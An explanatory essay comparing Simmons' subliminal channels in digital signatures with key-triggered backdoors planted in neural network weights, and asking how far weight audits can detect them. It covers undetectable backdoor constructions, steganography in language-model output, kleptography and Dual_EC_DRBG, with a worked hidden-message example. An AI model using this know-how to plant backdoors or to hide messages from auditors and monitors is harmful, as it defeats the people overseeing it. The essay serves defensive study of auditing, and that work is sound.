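# Simmons' subliminal channels and key-triggered backdoors in model weights: can a weight audit detect them?

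## What are subliminal channels, backdoors and weight audits?

A subliminal channel is a way to hide a message inside a valid signature or authenticated message so that only someone with a key can read it. Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories, introduced the idea in 1983. It grew out of work on verifying nuclear treaties, and he explained it with a story about two prisoners. They may write to each other, but a warden reads every letter before passing it on and can check the signature that proves who wrote it. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) showed how to hide a second message in the signature, even though the warden sees the whole letter.

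A company that downloads an AI model receives a file of weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. The company can read every weight and run the model on any input. It wants to know whether whoever trained the model planted a backdoor, a function that stays dormant until a particular kind of input appears. In a weight audit, an auditor examines the weights to find out, and may also run the model.

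The warden and the company both have complete access to an object that somebody else made, but that access may not reveal what the maker hid in it. For some signature schemes, it doesn't unless the warden can solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible to solve. For model weights, the answer is less settled and depends on the kind of network, what the hider could change and how much computing power the auditor has.

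Many companies are in the second position. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, describes a November 2026 report by the chairmen of two US House of Representatives committees, who found that both start-ups and Fortune 500 companies were adopting Chinese models with downloadable weights because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and its partner committee warn in the report that a firm can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products without disclosing where it came from, so an auditor may not know who trained it.

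### Signatures and nonces

A digital signature shows that a particular person approved a particular electronic message. The signer generates a pair of linked keys, a private signing key and a public verification key. According to the US Digital Signature Standard, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), anyone can verify a signature, but only the holder of the private key can generate one. Verification is a mechanical procedure that takes the public key, the message and the claimed signature, and outputs "accept" or "reject".

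A digital signature depends on the message, so a forger cannot reuse one message's signature on another. Cryptographers also require that even an attacker who has persuaded the signer to sign many messages of the attacker's choosing should have no feasible way to produce a valid signature on a new one.

Many schemes, including the two that Simmons worked with in the 1985 paper, also use a nonce, a fresh random number that the signer picks for each signature and keeps secret. Signing the same letter twice with different nonces produces two different signatures, and both pass verification. A single letter therefore has a huge number of valid signatures, and the signer chooses among them in private. Verification does not depend on how the signer chose the nonce. Pornin notes, in an Internet Engineering Task Force document on computing the nonce by a fixed procedure, that verifiers need not even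 be aware of how the signer generates it.

A subliminal channel exploits this freedom. If a letter has two valid signatures, and a friend knows which stands for "yes" and which for "no", the choice between them carries one bit of information, and the warden sees a correct signature either way.

### Weights, training and the planted function

A neural network turns an input into an output by arithmetic. Its simplest building block multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the total reaches some threshold and 0 otherwise. A network connects many such units in layers, usually with smoother rules than a hard threshold, and a large language model has billions of weights. It is easy to read the value of every weight, but none is labelled with its purpose.

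Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, use the example of a bank that wants a loan classifier, a network that decides whether to approve a loan based on the applicant's name, age, income, address and requested amount. To train it, a developer first sets the weights to random values (random initialisation), then adjusts them by gradient descent. The training program runs the network on past applications with known outcomes, measures the error, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that would reduce it. It repeats this many times.

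Training starts from random weights, so two honest runs on the same data produce different files, even if the resulting classifiers agree on nearly every application. An auditor therefore has no single correct file to compare with the suspect one and must use a reference distribution instead, meaning the range of models that honest training could have produced, each with its probability. The warden has the same difficulty. Anderson's *Stretching the Limits of Steganography* (steganography is concealing that a message exists) points out that the warden can do the job only with a model of what innocent messages look like, and that the risk for the prisoners is that the warden's model may be better than theirs. For a large network, the direct way to sample from the reference distribution is to repeat the training, which costs about as much as the original run. Few auditors can afford that, and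 they would also need the original data and training recipe.

Now suppose the bank hires an outside firm to do the training. The firm returns a classifier that does well on the bank's own test applications. It also approves any application that carries a secret pattern, called the trigger, in digits that hardly matter, such as the cents in three amounts on the form. In Goldwasser and colleagues' version, the firm could then run a "profile-cleaning" service, telling paying customers which digits to change so that the bank lends to them.

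Ordinary testing is unlikely to catch this. The three amounts have six digits of cents in total, so if those digits were random on ordinary forms, one application in a million would match the pattern by chance. A bank that tried 10,000 random applications would have about a 1% chance of including one with the pattern, and the tester would still have to notice that the approval was odd.

Anyone who sees a fixed pattern once can use it again, which is a weakness for the firm. A key-triggered backdoor can prevent this. Only someone who holds a secret key can feasibly produce its triggers, and the designer can make the right digits depend on the rest of the application, so that one customer's pattern is useless to the next, just as a signature on one letter is useless on another. This resemblance to signatures is what makes Simmons' work relevant to neural networks.

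### Detecting, recovering, removing

An auditor who suspects the bank's classifier may aim for detection, recovery or removal. Detection means deciding whether the file contains a backdoor. Recovery means finding the backdoor's trigger, a pattern that makes the classifier approve an application it would otherwise reject. Removal means producing a classifier that no longer responds to the trigger but still judges ordinary applications well.

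Detecting a backdoor doesn't guarantee finding an input that triggers it, though people often conflate the two tasks. One of the backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues construct places the checking procedure of a signature scheme inside the network. They don't try to hide this procedure from someone who reads the weights, so an expert might well find it. Yet even given the network's complete description, no efficient procedure can find any input on which the backdoored classifier and the original differ. A bank whose expert found the checking procedure would know enough to reject the model, but couldn't construct a rigged application to show to a court.

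The bank can also remove a backdoor without detecting it. It could discard the file and train its own classifier, without learning whether the old one had a backdoor. A less drastic defence, analysed by Goldwasser and colleagues, averages the model's outputs over many slightly altered copies of each input. If the trigger is a small enough change to the input, the averaging cancels its effect, whether or not anyone knew about the backdoor. The defence needs a bound on the size of that change, and heavier averaging makes the classifier less accurate on ordinary inputs.

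An auditor who finds something that acts like a trigger may still not have detected a backdoor. Honestly trained classifiers often have adversarial examples, which are small changes to an input that flip the output although nobody planted them. If altering two digits of an applicant's income turns a refusal into an approval, the auditor has found a flaw that the bank should care about whatever its origin, but needs more evidence to show that somebody put it there on purpose.

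A procedure that reliably finds triggers in backdoored models and finds none in honest models is also a detector. So a proof that no efficient test can detect a certain backdoor also shows that no efficient procedure of this kind can find its trigger, though it may still be possible to remove the backdoor.

### How good can a test be?

A test's distinguishing advantage measures how well it tells backdoored models from honest ones. It is the difference between the rates at which the test flags each kind, measured over many models of both. A test that flags 60% of backdoored models and 10% of honest ones has an advantage of 0.5. A test that flags every model catches every backdoor, but its advantage is zero because it also flags every honest model.

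Total variation distance (TV) gives the ceiling. Call the reference distribution $P$, and let $Q$ be the distribution of models that come out of the backdooring procedure. Any test with a yes-or-no verdict amounts to a set $A$ of models that it flags. The lecture notes *Total variation, statistical models, and lower bounds* (2025) define the distance as the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set:

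$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\sup_{A}\,|P(A)-Q(A)|$$

Total variation distance runs from 0, when two distributions are identical, to 1, when they don't overlap. In an audit, it is the largest advantage any test could have in telling them apart.

The same notes prove an equivalent description, in which runs of the two procedures are paired so that their outputs differ only with probability TV. At a distance of 0.1, an honest run and a backdooring run can therefore produce the same file nine times out of ten. No examination of that file could show which run it came from.

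To turn the distance into an accuracy, suppose a fair coin decides whether the auditor receives an honest model or a backdoored one. The test is right if it flags a backdoored model or passes an honest one, which happens with probability

$$\tfrac12\,Q(A)+\tfrac12\,\bigl(1-P(A)\bigr)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,\bigl(Q(A)-P(A)\bigr).$$

The best choice of $A$ makes the last bracket equal to the total variation distance (TV). With equal prior odds, the best possible test is therefore right with probability 1/2 + TV/2. This is 55% when TV = 0.1, barely better than guessing, and 95% when TV = 0.9.

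Real audits won't have the equal odds that the coin-toss game assumes for convenience. Suppose a test flags 95% of backdoored models and 5% of honest ones, an advantage of 0.9, and one model in a thousand has a backdoor. Out of a thousand models, the test will probably flag the backdoored one and about fifty honest ones. About 98% of its flags will then be wrong, even though the test is 95% accurate in the coin-toss game.

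Total variation distance allows the tester unlimited computing power, which real auditors don't have. Theorists call a test efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem size $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. Trying every possible key is the standard example of an inefficient test, because each extra bit in the key doubles the work. A 128-bit key has about $3.4\times10^{38}$ possible values, and a machine that tried a billion billion of them per second would need around ten trillion years to try them all. The definition covers only how running time grows, so it can't be used to work out how large a key or network must be before a particular attack becomes impractical.

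Two distributions are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient test has only a negligible advantage in telling them apart. An advantage is negligible if, as $n$ grows, it eventually falls below $1/n$, $1/n^2$, and one over any other fixed power of $n$. Goldwasser and colleagues base their formal definition of an undetectable backdoor on this idea, with one version for testers who can only query the model and a stronger one for testers who see all its weights.

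The computational and statistical standards can give very different results. Suppose a program stretches a random 128-bit key into a million bits that look random. It can produce at most $2^{128}$ different strings, a tiny fraction of all strings of that length. A tester with unlimited computing power could try every key to see whether any produces a given string, so the total variation distance between the program's output and true randomness is almost exactly 1. If the program is well designed, however, nobody knows an efficient test that does noticeably better than guessing.

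Anderson makes the same distinction between a warden limited to efficient computation and one able to examine every possible key. Anderson also assumes that the warden knows the hiding method, so secrecy depends on the key alone, and it is sensible to assume that a weight auditor knows the method too. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) applies the stricter standard to neural networks by measuring the total variation distance between complete descriptions of models, including every weight. A better algorithm may one day expose a backdoor that is only computationally undetectable, but it hardly helps when the total variation distance is small, because the file then contains almost nothing that distinguishes backdoored models from clean ones.

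## How did Simmons hide a message in a digital signature?

### Counting missiles without finding them

In 1978 the United States was considering a system that would let the USSR count its Minuteman missiles without learning which of 1,000 silos held them. According to *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998), the Soviets would accept the silos' reports only if each carried a digital signature that they could verify and the Americans could not forge. Otherwise the Americans could report a full silo as empty. The Americans needed the reports to reveal only the number of missiles, because a Soviet planner who knew which silos were full could aim a first strike at them.

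Klaus Schmeh, a cryptography blogger, retold Simmons' account of the equipment in a 2018 post on ScienceBlogs. Each silo would hold a sealed unit with sensors, a transmitter and a cryptographic module built by the Soviets. When the Soviets queried a silo, its unit would send back "missile" or "no missile" with a cryptographic checksum. The defence contractor TRW designed the system with the National Security Agency (NSA). The experts had already approved it when it reached Sandia, which was only supposed to help with the hardware. Simmons saw that a suitably built Soviet module could encode extra information in its answers.

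Ten extra bits would have been enough to identify one silo among 1,000, since $2^{10}=1{,}024$. Simmons recalls that the earliest channels carried only a couple of bits, but at two bits per report, a module could have identified its silo in five reports. According to Schmeh, the NSA thought the trick worked in theory but would be easy to prevent in practice. The United States never built the system, which Simmons attributed to its cost.

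Parts of this story are uncertain. Schmeh relied on an account that Simmons wrote about twenty years after the event, with diagrams based on old notes that Simmons no longer understood, and Schmeh couldn't work out from it how the original trick worked. Accounts of the mathematics also differ. *The Newton Channel* (Anderson, Vaudenay and colleagues, 1996) says that the vulnerable design used discrete logarithms, while a reader of Schmeh's post says that Simmons refers to the Rabin cryptosystem, which relies on the difficulty of factoring.

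The missile numbers are doubtful too. In Schmeh's version, the SALT II arms treaty of 1979 limited the United States to 100 Minuteman missiles, which trucks would shuttle between silos in a "shell game". Another reader objected that the treaty required no such cut, and Schmeh wondered whether Simmons had confused Minuteman with the newer MX missile. The reader was right about the treaty, which set a combined limit of 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers for each side, falling to 2,250, and let each side choose the mix (Nuclear Threat Initiative, *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT II)*). It never entered into force. Along with the treaty, both governments signed a count of their weapons, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces (FAS, 1979). That count lists 1,054 American launchers for intercontinental missiles.

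The shell game President Carter approved in 1979 was for the MX missile. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Peacekeeper by Fits and Starts* (2019) describes 200 missiles, each hidden in one of its own 23 shelters, and a removable plug in every shelter roof so the Soviets could look in at set times. President Reagan cancelled the plan. The U.S. Department of Defense's *ICBM and Strategic Force Modernization Options* (1979) describes an earlier version with 5,200 shelters, also for new missiles, in which one Minuteman III would be retired for each new missile.

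Still, Simmons may have remembered the missile correctly. His account is set a year before Carter's decision, when the Air Force was considering many ways to base its missiles. *MX Missile Basing*, a 1981 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, also covers shelters for both MX and Minuteman III, and warns that they would require more detailed verification procedures than negotiators had ever agreed on. So the figure of 100 is wrong as a treaty limit, but a plan to hide Minutemen is plausible. The cryptography doesn't depend on these details, and in the 1985 paper Simmons traces the problem to a different treaty, a ban on nuclear tests.

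### The prisoners and the two keys

The treaty work was classified, so in 1983 Simmons presented the problem to other cryptographers as the story of the prisoners and the warden. *On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998) calls the story "a ruse" to get academics to pay attention, and points out that the ruse was itself a case of hiding information.

The prisoners are accomplices who want to plan an escape. The warden lets them write because he hopes to fool one of them with a forged or altered letter. The prisoners expect this, so they will write only if they can authenticate each letter. The warden expects an escape plan, so he will pass on only letters he can read in full. In the treaty version, the Soviet module in the silo and its owners in Moscow are the prisoners, and the United States is the warden.

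The prisoners therefore need a system in which the warden can read letters but can't write them. An ordinary cipher uses a single key for encrypting and decrypting, so if the warden has the key in advance, he can forge letters. The prisoners can give him the key only after each letter has gone through, and until then he has to trust them. With a two-key cipher, they can give him the decryption key at the start and keep the encryption key to themselves.

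In Simmons' example of authentication, the sender appends sixteen zeros to a 48-bit message and encrypts the result as one 64-bit block. The receiver decrypts the block and accepts it only if the result ends in sixteen zeros. A warden without the encryption key can do no better than submit a random block, which has a 1 in 65,536 ($2^{16}$) chance of passing.

The prisoners cheat by having two secret encryption keys when the warden believes there is one. One decryption key works for both, so every message has two ciphertexts that decrypt to the same text. The sender encrypts with the first key to send a hidden 0 and with the second to send a hidden 1. The warden decrypts the ciphertext, finds an innocent message and passes the ciphertext on. The receiver also decrypts it, then encrypts the message under each key to see which one reproduces the ciphertext he received.

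Hiding one bit in each block doubles the number of blocks that count as authentic, so a random forgery passes one time in 32,768 instead of one in 65,536. The prisoners lose one bit of authentication in exchange for one bit of secret communication, and Simmons showed that each further hidden bit takes away another bit of authentication. If they hid 15 bits in every block, half of all random blocks would pass as genuine and the warden could easily forge letters. The secure example in the 1983 paper, which relied on the difficulty of factoring a product of three primes, also couldn't be extended to carry large amounts of hidden text.

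### The spare bits in a signature

A year later Simmons had a channel that sacrificed no authentication. Two new signature schemes had appeared, one from Ong, Schnorr and Shamir and one from ElGamal. In both, a signature is a pair of numbers, each about as long as the message. If the message is $l$ bits long, the sender transmits about $3l$ bits, $l$ for the message and $2l$ for the signature.

Only half of the signature's bits protect against forgery. About $2^{2l}$ pairs of numbers are possible, and about $2^l$ of them are valid signatures for any given message. A random pair therefore passes with probability $2^l/2^{2l}=1/2^l$, which is $l$ bits of authentication. The signer's choice among the $2^l$ valid signatures can carry another $l$ bits. Simmons described these bits as "wasted" because an honest signer chooses at random. A dishonest signer can use them to send a hidden message the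 same length as the open one, without changing a forger's chances.

The scheme by Ong, Schnorr and Shamir seemed better suited to carrying a hidden message because it needed little computation. To sign a message $m$, the signer found two numbers satisfying $s_1^2+k s_2^2=m$, where $k$ was public and all arithmetic used remainders after division by a large number $n$. The designers believed that nobody could solve this equation without a secret number related to $k$. John Pollard found a way to solve it without the secret in the week after Simmons presented the channel at a conference in 1984. Anyone could then forge signatures.

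Simmons added a postscript conceding that the most practical version of the channel was gone, but maintained that the concept still held. This was fair, because Pollard had shown that outsiders could produce valid signatures, a fault in the scheme that has no bearing on whether a signer can hide a message in the choice among them. The same channel worked in ElGamal's scheme, which Pollard's attack did not affect.

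### A worked example

ElGamal's scheme uses arithmetic modulo a prime $p$, so after every step the signer keeps only the remainder on division by $p$. The primes used in practice have hundreds of digits, but with $p=23$ the calculation is small enough to do on paper.

Everyone knows $p$ and a base $w=5$, whose powers run through all the numbers from 1 to 22 before they repeat. The signer picks a secret signing key $u=7$ and publishes

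$$k=w^u=5^7=17 \pmod{23}.$$

Recovering 7 from 17 means finding a discrete logarithm, the power to which 5 must be raised to give 17. Trial and error works easily here, but nobody knows a feasible method for a large, well-chosen prime.

An honest signer would now pick a random nonce $r$ that shares no factor with $p-1=22$. The dishonest signer replaces the nonce with the hidden message, $m^*=3$. The open message is $m=19$. The signature is a pair $(x,y)$, and the first number is

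$$x=w^{m^*}=5^3=125=10 \pmod{23}.$$

The signer finds the second number from the equation $m=ux+m^*y$. This one uses remainders on division by 22, because powers of 5 repeat every 22 steps:

$$19=7\times10+3y \pmod{22}.$$

Since 70 leaves a remainder of 4, this becomes $3y=15$, so $y=5$. The signer sends the message 19 with the signature $(10,5)$.

The warden checks it by comparing $w^m$ with $k^x x^y$. The two must agree, because $k^x x^y$ is $w^{ux}$ times $w^{m^*y}$, which is $w^{ux+m^*y}=w^m$. Here

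$$5^{19}=7 \quad\text{and}\quad 17^{10}\times10^5=4\times19=76=7 \pmod{23}.$$

The signature is valid. The friend makes the same check, and then uses the secret key $u=7$, which the signer shared beforehand, to solve for the hidden message:

$$m^*=y^{-1}(m-ux)=5^{-1}\times(19-70)=9\times15=135=3 \pmod{22}.$$

Here $5^{-1}$ means the number whose product with 5 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 22. That number is 9, because $5 \times 9 = 45 = 2 \times 22 + 1$.

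An honest signer whose random nonce happened to be 3 would have sent the same signature, $(10,5)$, so the warden cannot tell from the full message and signature that anything is hidden.

### What can give the channel away

Simmons judged that detecting this channel would be as hard as breaking the signature scheme. Detecting it in a single signature is even harder, because no amount of computing power can reveal whether the signer of $(10,5)$ chose 3 by chance or on purpose. Anderson, Vaudenay and colleagues say that nobody can detect the hidden information in any one signature "even in principle".

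A warden who collects many signatures can also look for statistical patterns across them. Honest nonces are random and independent of each other. If the hidden messages have exactly the same distribution, so do the signatures, and the total variation distance between honest and dishonest correspondence is zero. Ordinary language isn't random in this way, and a prisoner who used "tonight at nine" as a nonce would run a serious risk of detection because the warden can test guesses. In the example, a warden who suspects that the hidden message is 3 can calculate $5^3=10$ and see that it matches $x$. With a realistic prime he couldn't try every possible nonce, but he could try a few million likely phrases.

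The prisoners can avoid this by encrypting the hidden message under a second secret key, so that what goes into the signature looks random. This also protects them if the warden gets the signing key $u$. He could then calculate the nonce behind every letter, just as the friend does, and nonces that spelled out words would prove that the prisoners were hiding messages. If the messages are encrypted, he can't distinguish the nonces from random numbers unless he also breaks the second cipher. With a conventional cipher, the channel is only computationally hidden, since a warden with unlimited computing power could try every key.

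Repeating a nonce is much worse. Suppose the signer sends the same hidden message, 3, with a second letter, $m=10$. The first number of the signature is again 10, and the second comes out as 2. The warden notices that two signatures begin with the same number, which with a large prime would almost never happen by chance. Writing $r$ for the unknown nonce, he subtracts one signing equation from the other, and the secret key drops out:

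$$19-10=r(5-2) \pmod{22}.$$

So $9=3r$ and the nonce is 3. Substituting this into the first equation gives $10u=4$, which has two solutions, 7 and 18. Only 7 matches the public key, since $5^7=17$. With this signing key, the warden can read every hidden message that the prisoners didn't also encrypt, and he can sign letters in the prisoner's name.

Even so, a repeated nonce doesn't prove that anyone used a subliminal channel. Anderson, Vaudenay and colleagues note that bugs cause regularities in many random number generators, and an honest signer with a faulty generator could also repeat a nonce. The warden would have broken the prisoner's signatures without learning whether they hid a message.

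### A friend who can forge

The friend needs the signing key to read the hidden message, and can use the same key to sign as the sender. Simmons' *A Secure Subliminal Channel (?)*, a paper for a 1985 conference, describes this as a weakness of every subliminal channel devised up to then. It matters when the sender wants to send hidden messages to people without letting them sign on the sender's behalf. It wouldn't have mattered to the Soviets, who would have owned both the module in the silo and the receiver in Moscow.

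Simmons proposed a fix based on another new signature scheme, by Brickell and DeLaurentis. The signer makes the public key by multiplying three secret primes together, one of them twice, and gives the friend only the smallest prime. The signer then constructs each signature so that dividing it by this prime leaves the hidden message as the remainder. Signing requires all three primes, and the friend would have to factor a very large number to find the other two. Simmons was cautious about whether this fix would last, because so many signature schemes had been broken soon after publication that hiding channels in them had become "a high risk venture". Simmons lists ElGamal's scheme among the broken ones, but the paper cites no attack on it.

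In August 1991 NIST proposed the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA), which was based on ElGamal's scheme and became a US standard. Simmons (1994), in *Subliminal Communication is Easy Using the DSA*, found that DSA was even better for hiding messages than ElGamal's scheme.

The older scheme was awkward to use. A nonce must share no factor with $p-1$, so in the example only ten values can serve as hidden messages (the odd numbers below 22, except 11). The friend can also have trouble reading a message when $y$ shares a factor with $p-1$. In the second letter above, where $y=2$, the friend has to solve $2m^*=6$ modulo 22, which gives both 3 and 14. The friend can check each against $x$ to find that 3 is right, but with a large prime and an unlucky $y$ there could be too many candidates to check. DSA does the corresponding arithmetic modulo a prime, where every number except zero has an inverse,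 so every nonzero value works as a hidden message and the friend can always recover it easily.

This channel still requires the friend to hold the signing key. Simmons calls it broadband because it uses all the bits of the signature that don't protect against forgery. DSA also has two narrowband channels, which carry much less but don't make the friend any better able to forge signatures than a stranger. The sender does nearly all the computation in one, and the receiver does in the other. The total is about the same, so the parties can assign the work to whoever has the better computer, according to the abstract of a companion paper by Simmons that Timothy May posted to a mailing list in *Subliminal Channels in the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA)* (May, 1993).

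Anderson and colleagues describe a narrowband channel in ElGamal's scheme, in which the signer tries one nonce after another until the signature contains the wanted bits in an agreed place. Ten bits take about a thousand tries, and every further bit doubles the work, so forty would take about a trillion. Ten bits per signature is enough for some purposes. Anderson and colleagues suggest that a government could hide a citizen's arrest record, HIV status or political reliability in the signature on an identity card. The maker of a signing device could also use such a channel to leak the owner's signing key, a kind of attack called kleptography.

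Simmons had asked whether a broadband channel could exist that didn't compromise the signing key. Anderson and colleagues answered that ElGamal's scheme already had one, which they named the Newton channel. It works because $p-1$ is not prime. Signing modulo $p-1$ amounts to signing separately modulo each of its factors, so the signer can share the key for some factors and keep it secret for others. If $p-1$ has two large prime factors, the signer can tell the friend the signing key's remainder on division by the first and keep the rest of the key secret. The friend can then read a message hidden in the nonce's remainder on division by that factor, but doesn't know enough of the key to sign.

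A signer who hides a message using the small factors of $p-1$ needn't share anything with the reader. Anyone can calculate the remainders when the signing key is divided by those factors, so anyone who knows to look can read the message. Reading $v$ bits takes roughly $2^{v/2}$ steps, compared with $2^v$ for trial and error. Forty bits would need about a million steps instead of a trillion, and once a reader has done the work for one signature, later ones are trivial to decode. The prime in the original DSA proposal, used with ElGamal's scheme, would have given a public channel of about 352 bits per signature and exposed more than two thirds of every signing key.

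The Newton channel only partly gives Simmons what he asked for. The signer doesn't have to hand over the whole key, but must give up exactly as many bits of it as each signature hides. Anderson and colleagues thought a more precise version of Simmons' suspicion that no such channel existed might be correct, but left the question open.

The Newton channel also changed the argument about DSA. Simmons had called DSA "the most hospitable setting for subliminal communications discovered to date", and some people suspected that its designers had intended this. A senior NSA official denied it at a conference in 1993. Anderson and colleagues sided with the official, because DSA works in a group of prime order, which leaves no smaller factors for a Newton channel to use. Their conclusion that the design minimises the covert use of signatures is too strong if it covers every kind of channel. A signer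 who is willing to share the signing key still has a broadband channel that is easier to use than ElGamal's, and a signer who isn't can try nonces until the right bits appear. To prevent this too, a scheme has to remove the signer's free choice of nonce, which cryptographers attempt with subliminal-free signatures.

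## How closely do model weights resemble signatures as a hiding place?

A developer who trains a network also makes free choices, such as the random starting weights. Simmons' story carries over to model weights like this:

| Subliminal channel | Key-triggered backdoor |
|---|---|
| Signer | Developer who trains the model |
| Designated receiver (the friend with a key) | Key holder, who can produce triggers |
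| Warden | Auditor |
| Overt message | Ordinary behaviour |
| Signature check | Acceptance tests |
| Nonce | Random choices that the training specification leaves open |

In both columns, the rules allow many different outputs, and the maker chooses among them in private. Wherever that is true, the maker may be able to hide something in the choice.

Horel, Park and colleagues (2018), in *How to Subvert Backdoored Encryption*, took this principle to an extreme by imagining a government that forces its citizens to use one encryption scheme and holds all the keys. Encryption uses fresh random numbers, as signing does, so one text has many valid ciphertexts. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, two citizens who have never met can still exchange hidden messages, a few bits per ciphertext. This works even if the government can recover the random numbers behind every ciphertext, so seeing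 everything that went into an object doesn't necessarily reveal what its maker hid in it.

Having many valid outputs isn't always enough to hide a message, though. Horel and colleagues also prove that two strangers can't communicate this way if the warden knows their method beforehand and can design the innocent messages to defeat it. The citizens avoid this problem only because the government wants its scheme to keep out foreign spies, which limits how it can design the ciphertexts.

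A network has far more spare capacity than a signature. *Co(ve)rtex* (2023), a study of models as storage, found that removing up to 95% of the 23.5 million parameters of ResNet50, an image classifier, hardly changed its accuracy. At 32 bits per parameter, that 95% could hold about 700 million bits, compared with a few hundred in a typical nonce. But data stored there might look nothing like the weights of an honestly trained network, so the extra capacity doesn't guarantee concealment.

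Some researchers connect their own work to Simmons, but that work doesn't concern weights. Mächtle, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *Steganography Without Modification*, hide messages in the text a language model writes. The model picks each word or word fragment partly at random, using a generator that starts from a number called the seed. The sender uses a 32-bit message as the seed. A receiver with the same model and prompt finds the message by testing all four billion seeds against the text, which takes about 35 seconds. Mächtle and colleagues compare this randomness to a signature's nonce and credit Simmons with the underlying idea. Horel and colleagues also trace part of their method to his 1983 paper.

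Research on weights starts from work other than Simmons'. Goldwasser and colleagues relate their backdoors to later work by Adam Young and Moti Yung on sabotaged cryptography. The pairings in the table are therefore an interpretation, not a published result, and they are inexact in four ways.

### A model has no exact check

Everyone who verifies a signature gets the same result, and a signature only has to pass verification to be valid. The signature $(10,5)$ in the ElGamal example was valid even though it carried a hidden 3. However, a backdoored model that passes every acceptance test is still a bad model, because it does something the customer would have forbidden.

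Customers seldom have a specification that would rule this out. In one scenario from Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors*, a company with no machine learning experts supplies the training data, lets someone else choose the network and training method, and only tests the finished model. As with the bank's loan classifier, such tests reveal little about how the model handles deliberately altered inputs.

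The developer also has more places to hide things than a signer, whose only free choice is the nonce. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) lists the routes by which information about a trigger can reach a model: the training examples, their labels, the randomness of training, direct edits to the weights, a secret supplied with the input, and an outside service that the model calls. A customer who dictates the data and the algorithm closes some of these routes but may leave the developer in control of the randomness, which is enough for some backdoors.

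The lack of an exact check helps the auditor too. In Simmons' story, the warden has agreed to pass on any letter he can read and verify, but a customer can reject a model for any reason. One reason might be a structure that honest training would be unlikely to produce, such as a signature-checking procedure inside a loan classifier.

### Nobody can describe honest weights exactly

An honest signer picks each nonce at random from a known range, with every number equally likely. A dishonest signer can imitate this by encrypting the hidden message and using the result as the nonce.

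Unlike signatures, honestly trained weights have no known distribution. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) call describing that distribution an open problem. Honest training leaves strong patterns in the weights, so an auditor who finds one may have found a backdoor or a useful feature the network learned. Eggen and colleagues know of no general way to tell which. Without a known distribution, it is also hard for the hider to prove that backdoored weights match honest ones, and Eggen and colleagues can only conjecture that their own backdoor is undetectable.

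Bogdanov and colleagues avoid this problem by hiding their backdoor in a layer that training never changes. An honest developer draws this first layer's weights independently from a bell curve, so their distribution is known by assumption. A dishonest developer changes only the method of drawing them. The layer therefore resembles a nonce much more closely than trained weights do.

Even here the imitation is slightly worse than in the best cryptographic cases. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that some number-theoretic constructions are so symmetrical that planted and honest versions have exactly the same distribution. Neural networks calculate with real numbers and lack this symmetry, so an efficient test can detect the planting with a small advantage, roughly $\sqrt{m/n}$ for a layer with $n$ inputs and $m$ outputs. The advantage shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows relative to $m$, but it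 isn't negligible in the cryptographic sense.

### A backdoor has to run

Simmons' friend reads the hidden message in private, with a key that the warden never sees. But a backdoor has to work inside the victim's copy of the model, so the weights must contain whatever recognises the trigger. Kaneko makes this precise for what he calls self-contained backdoors, which recognise the trigger using only the weights and the input. A backdoor that relies on an outside server to recognise the trigger falls outside this definition, and the model's owner can deal with it by controlling network connections.

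An auditor who has the weights also has any key stored in them, which affects what kind of key the developer can use. If the weights check triggers with the same secret key that creates them, an auditor who works out how the weights use that key can create triggers too. A signature-based backdoor avoids this because its weights need only the public verification key, and the developer keeps the signing key.

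Unlike reading a subliminal message, which leaves no trace with the warden, using a backdoor can leave evidence, because the triggered input has to pass through the victim's system, where logs may record it. Old triggers for a signature-based backdoor don't help anyone make new ones, but this isn't true of some of the backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues hide from people who inspect the weights. The attacker triggers these by adding the same secret change to every input, so anyone who compares one triggered input with its original can trigger the backdoor again.

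### Kleptography

Young and Yung studied how to build this kind of one-way protection into sabotaged products, a subject they named kleptography in 1997. Suppose a manufacturer puts its own public key inside a device that generates cryptographic keys. The device encrypts its owner's secret under the manufacturer's key and disguises the result as part of its normal output. Only the manufacturer, who has the matching private key, can recover the secret. In a well-designed attack, nobody else can feasibly tell the output from that of an untampered device.

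An engineer who takes a kleptographic device apart will find the mechanism and the public key, but can't use them to read what it leaks. If the Soviet module in a missile silo had used an ordinary shared key, an American who extracted the key could have read every hidden message. Kleptography is therefore a closer model than Simmons' channel for weights, which a developer ships to people who can inspect every part. The two are still closely related. Mächtle and colleagues cite a proof by Berndt and Liskiewicz that successfully replacing an encryption algorithm with one that leaks secrets is formally equivalent to secure steganography.

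The best-known suspected case is Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that NIST standardised in 2006. The standard fixes two points, $P$ and $Q$, on an elliptic curve, which is a curve whose points can be added together. Multiplying a point by a number means adding it to itself that many times. On a well-chosen curve, nobody knows a feasible way to recover the number from the original point and the result.

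At each step the generator holds a secret number $s$. It calculates $sQ$ and outputs most of the digits of one coordinate, then uses $sP$ to get its next secret number. Now suppose that somebody knows a number $d$ for which $P=dQ$. That person can work out $sQ$ from the output, after guessing the few missing digits, and multiply it by $d$:

$$d(sQ)=s(dQ)=sP.$$

This gives the generator's next secret number, which determines all later outputs. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, then at Microsoft, pointed out the possibility in 2007. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 strengthened the suspicion that the NSA knew $d$, and NIST withdrew the generator the next year.

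Some $d$ links the two points even if an honest designer chose both at random, so an investigator who somehow calculated $d$ would still not know whether the designer had known it. Similarly, the pairs of inputs that Bogdanov and colleagues' backdoor exploits also exist in networks of the same type built by honest developers, but only a dishonest developer can feasibly find them.

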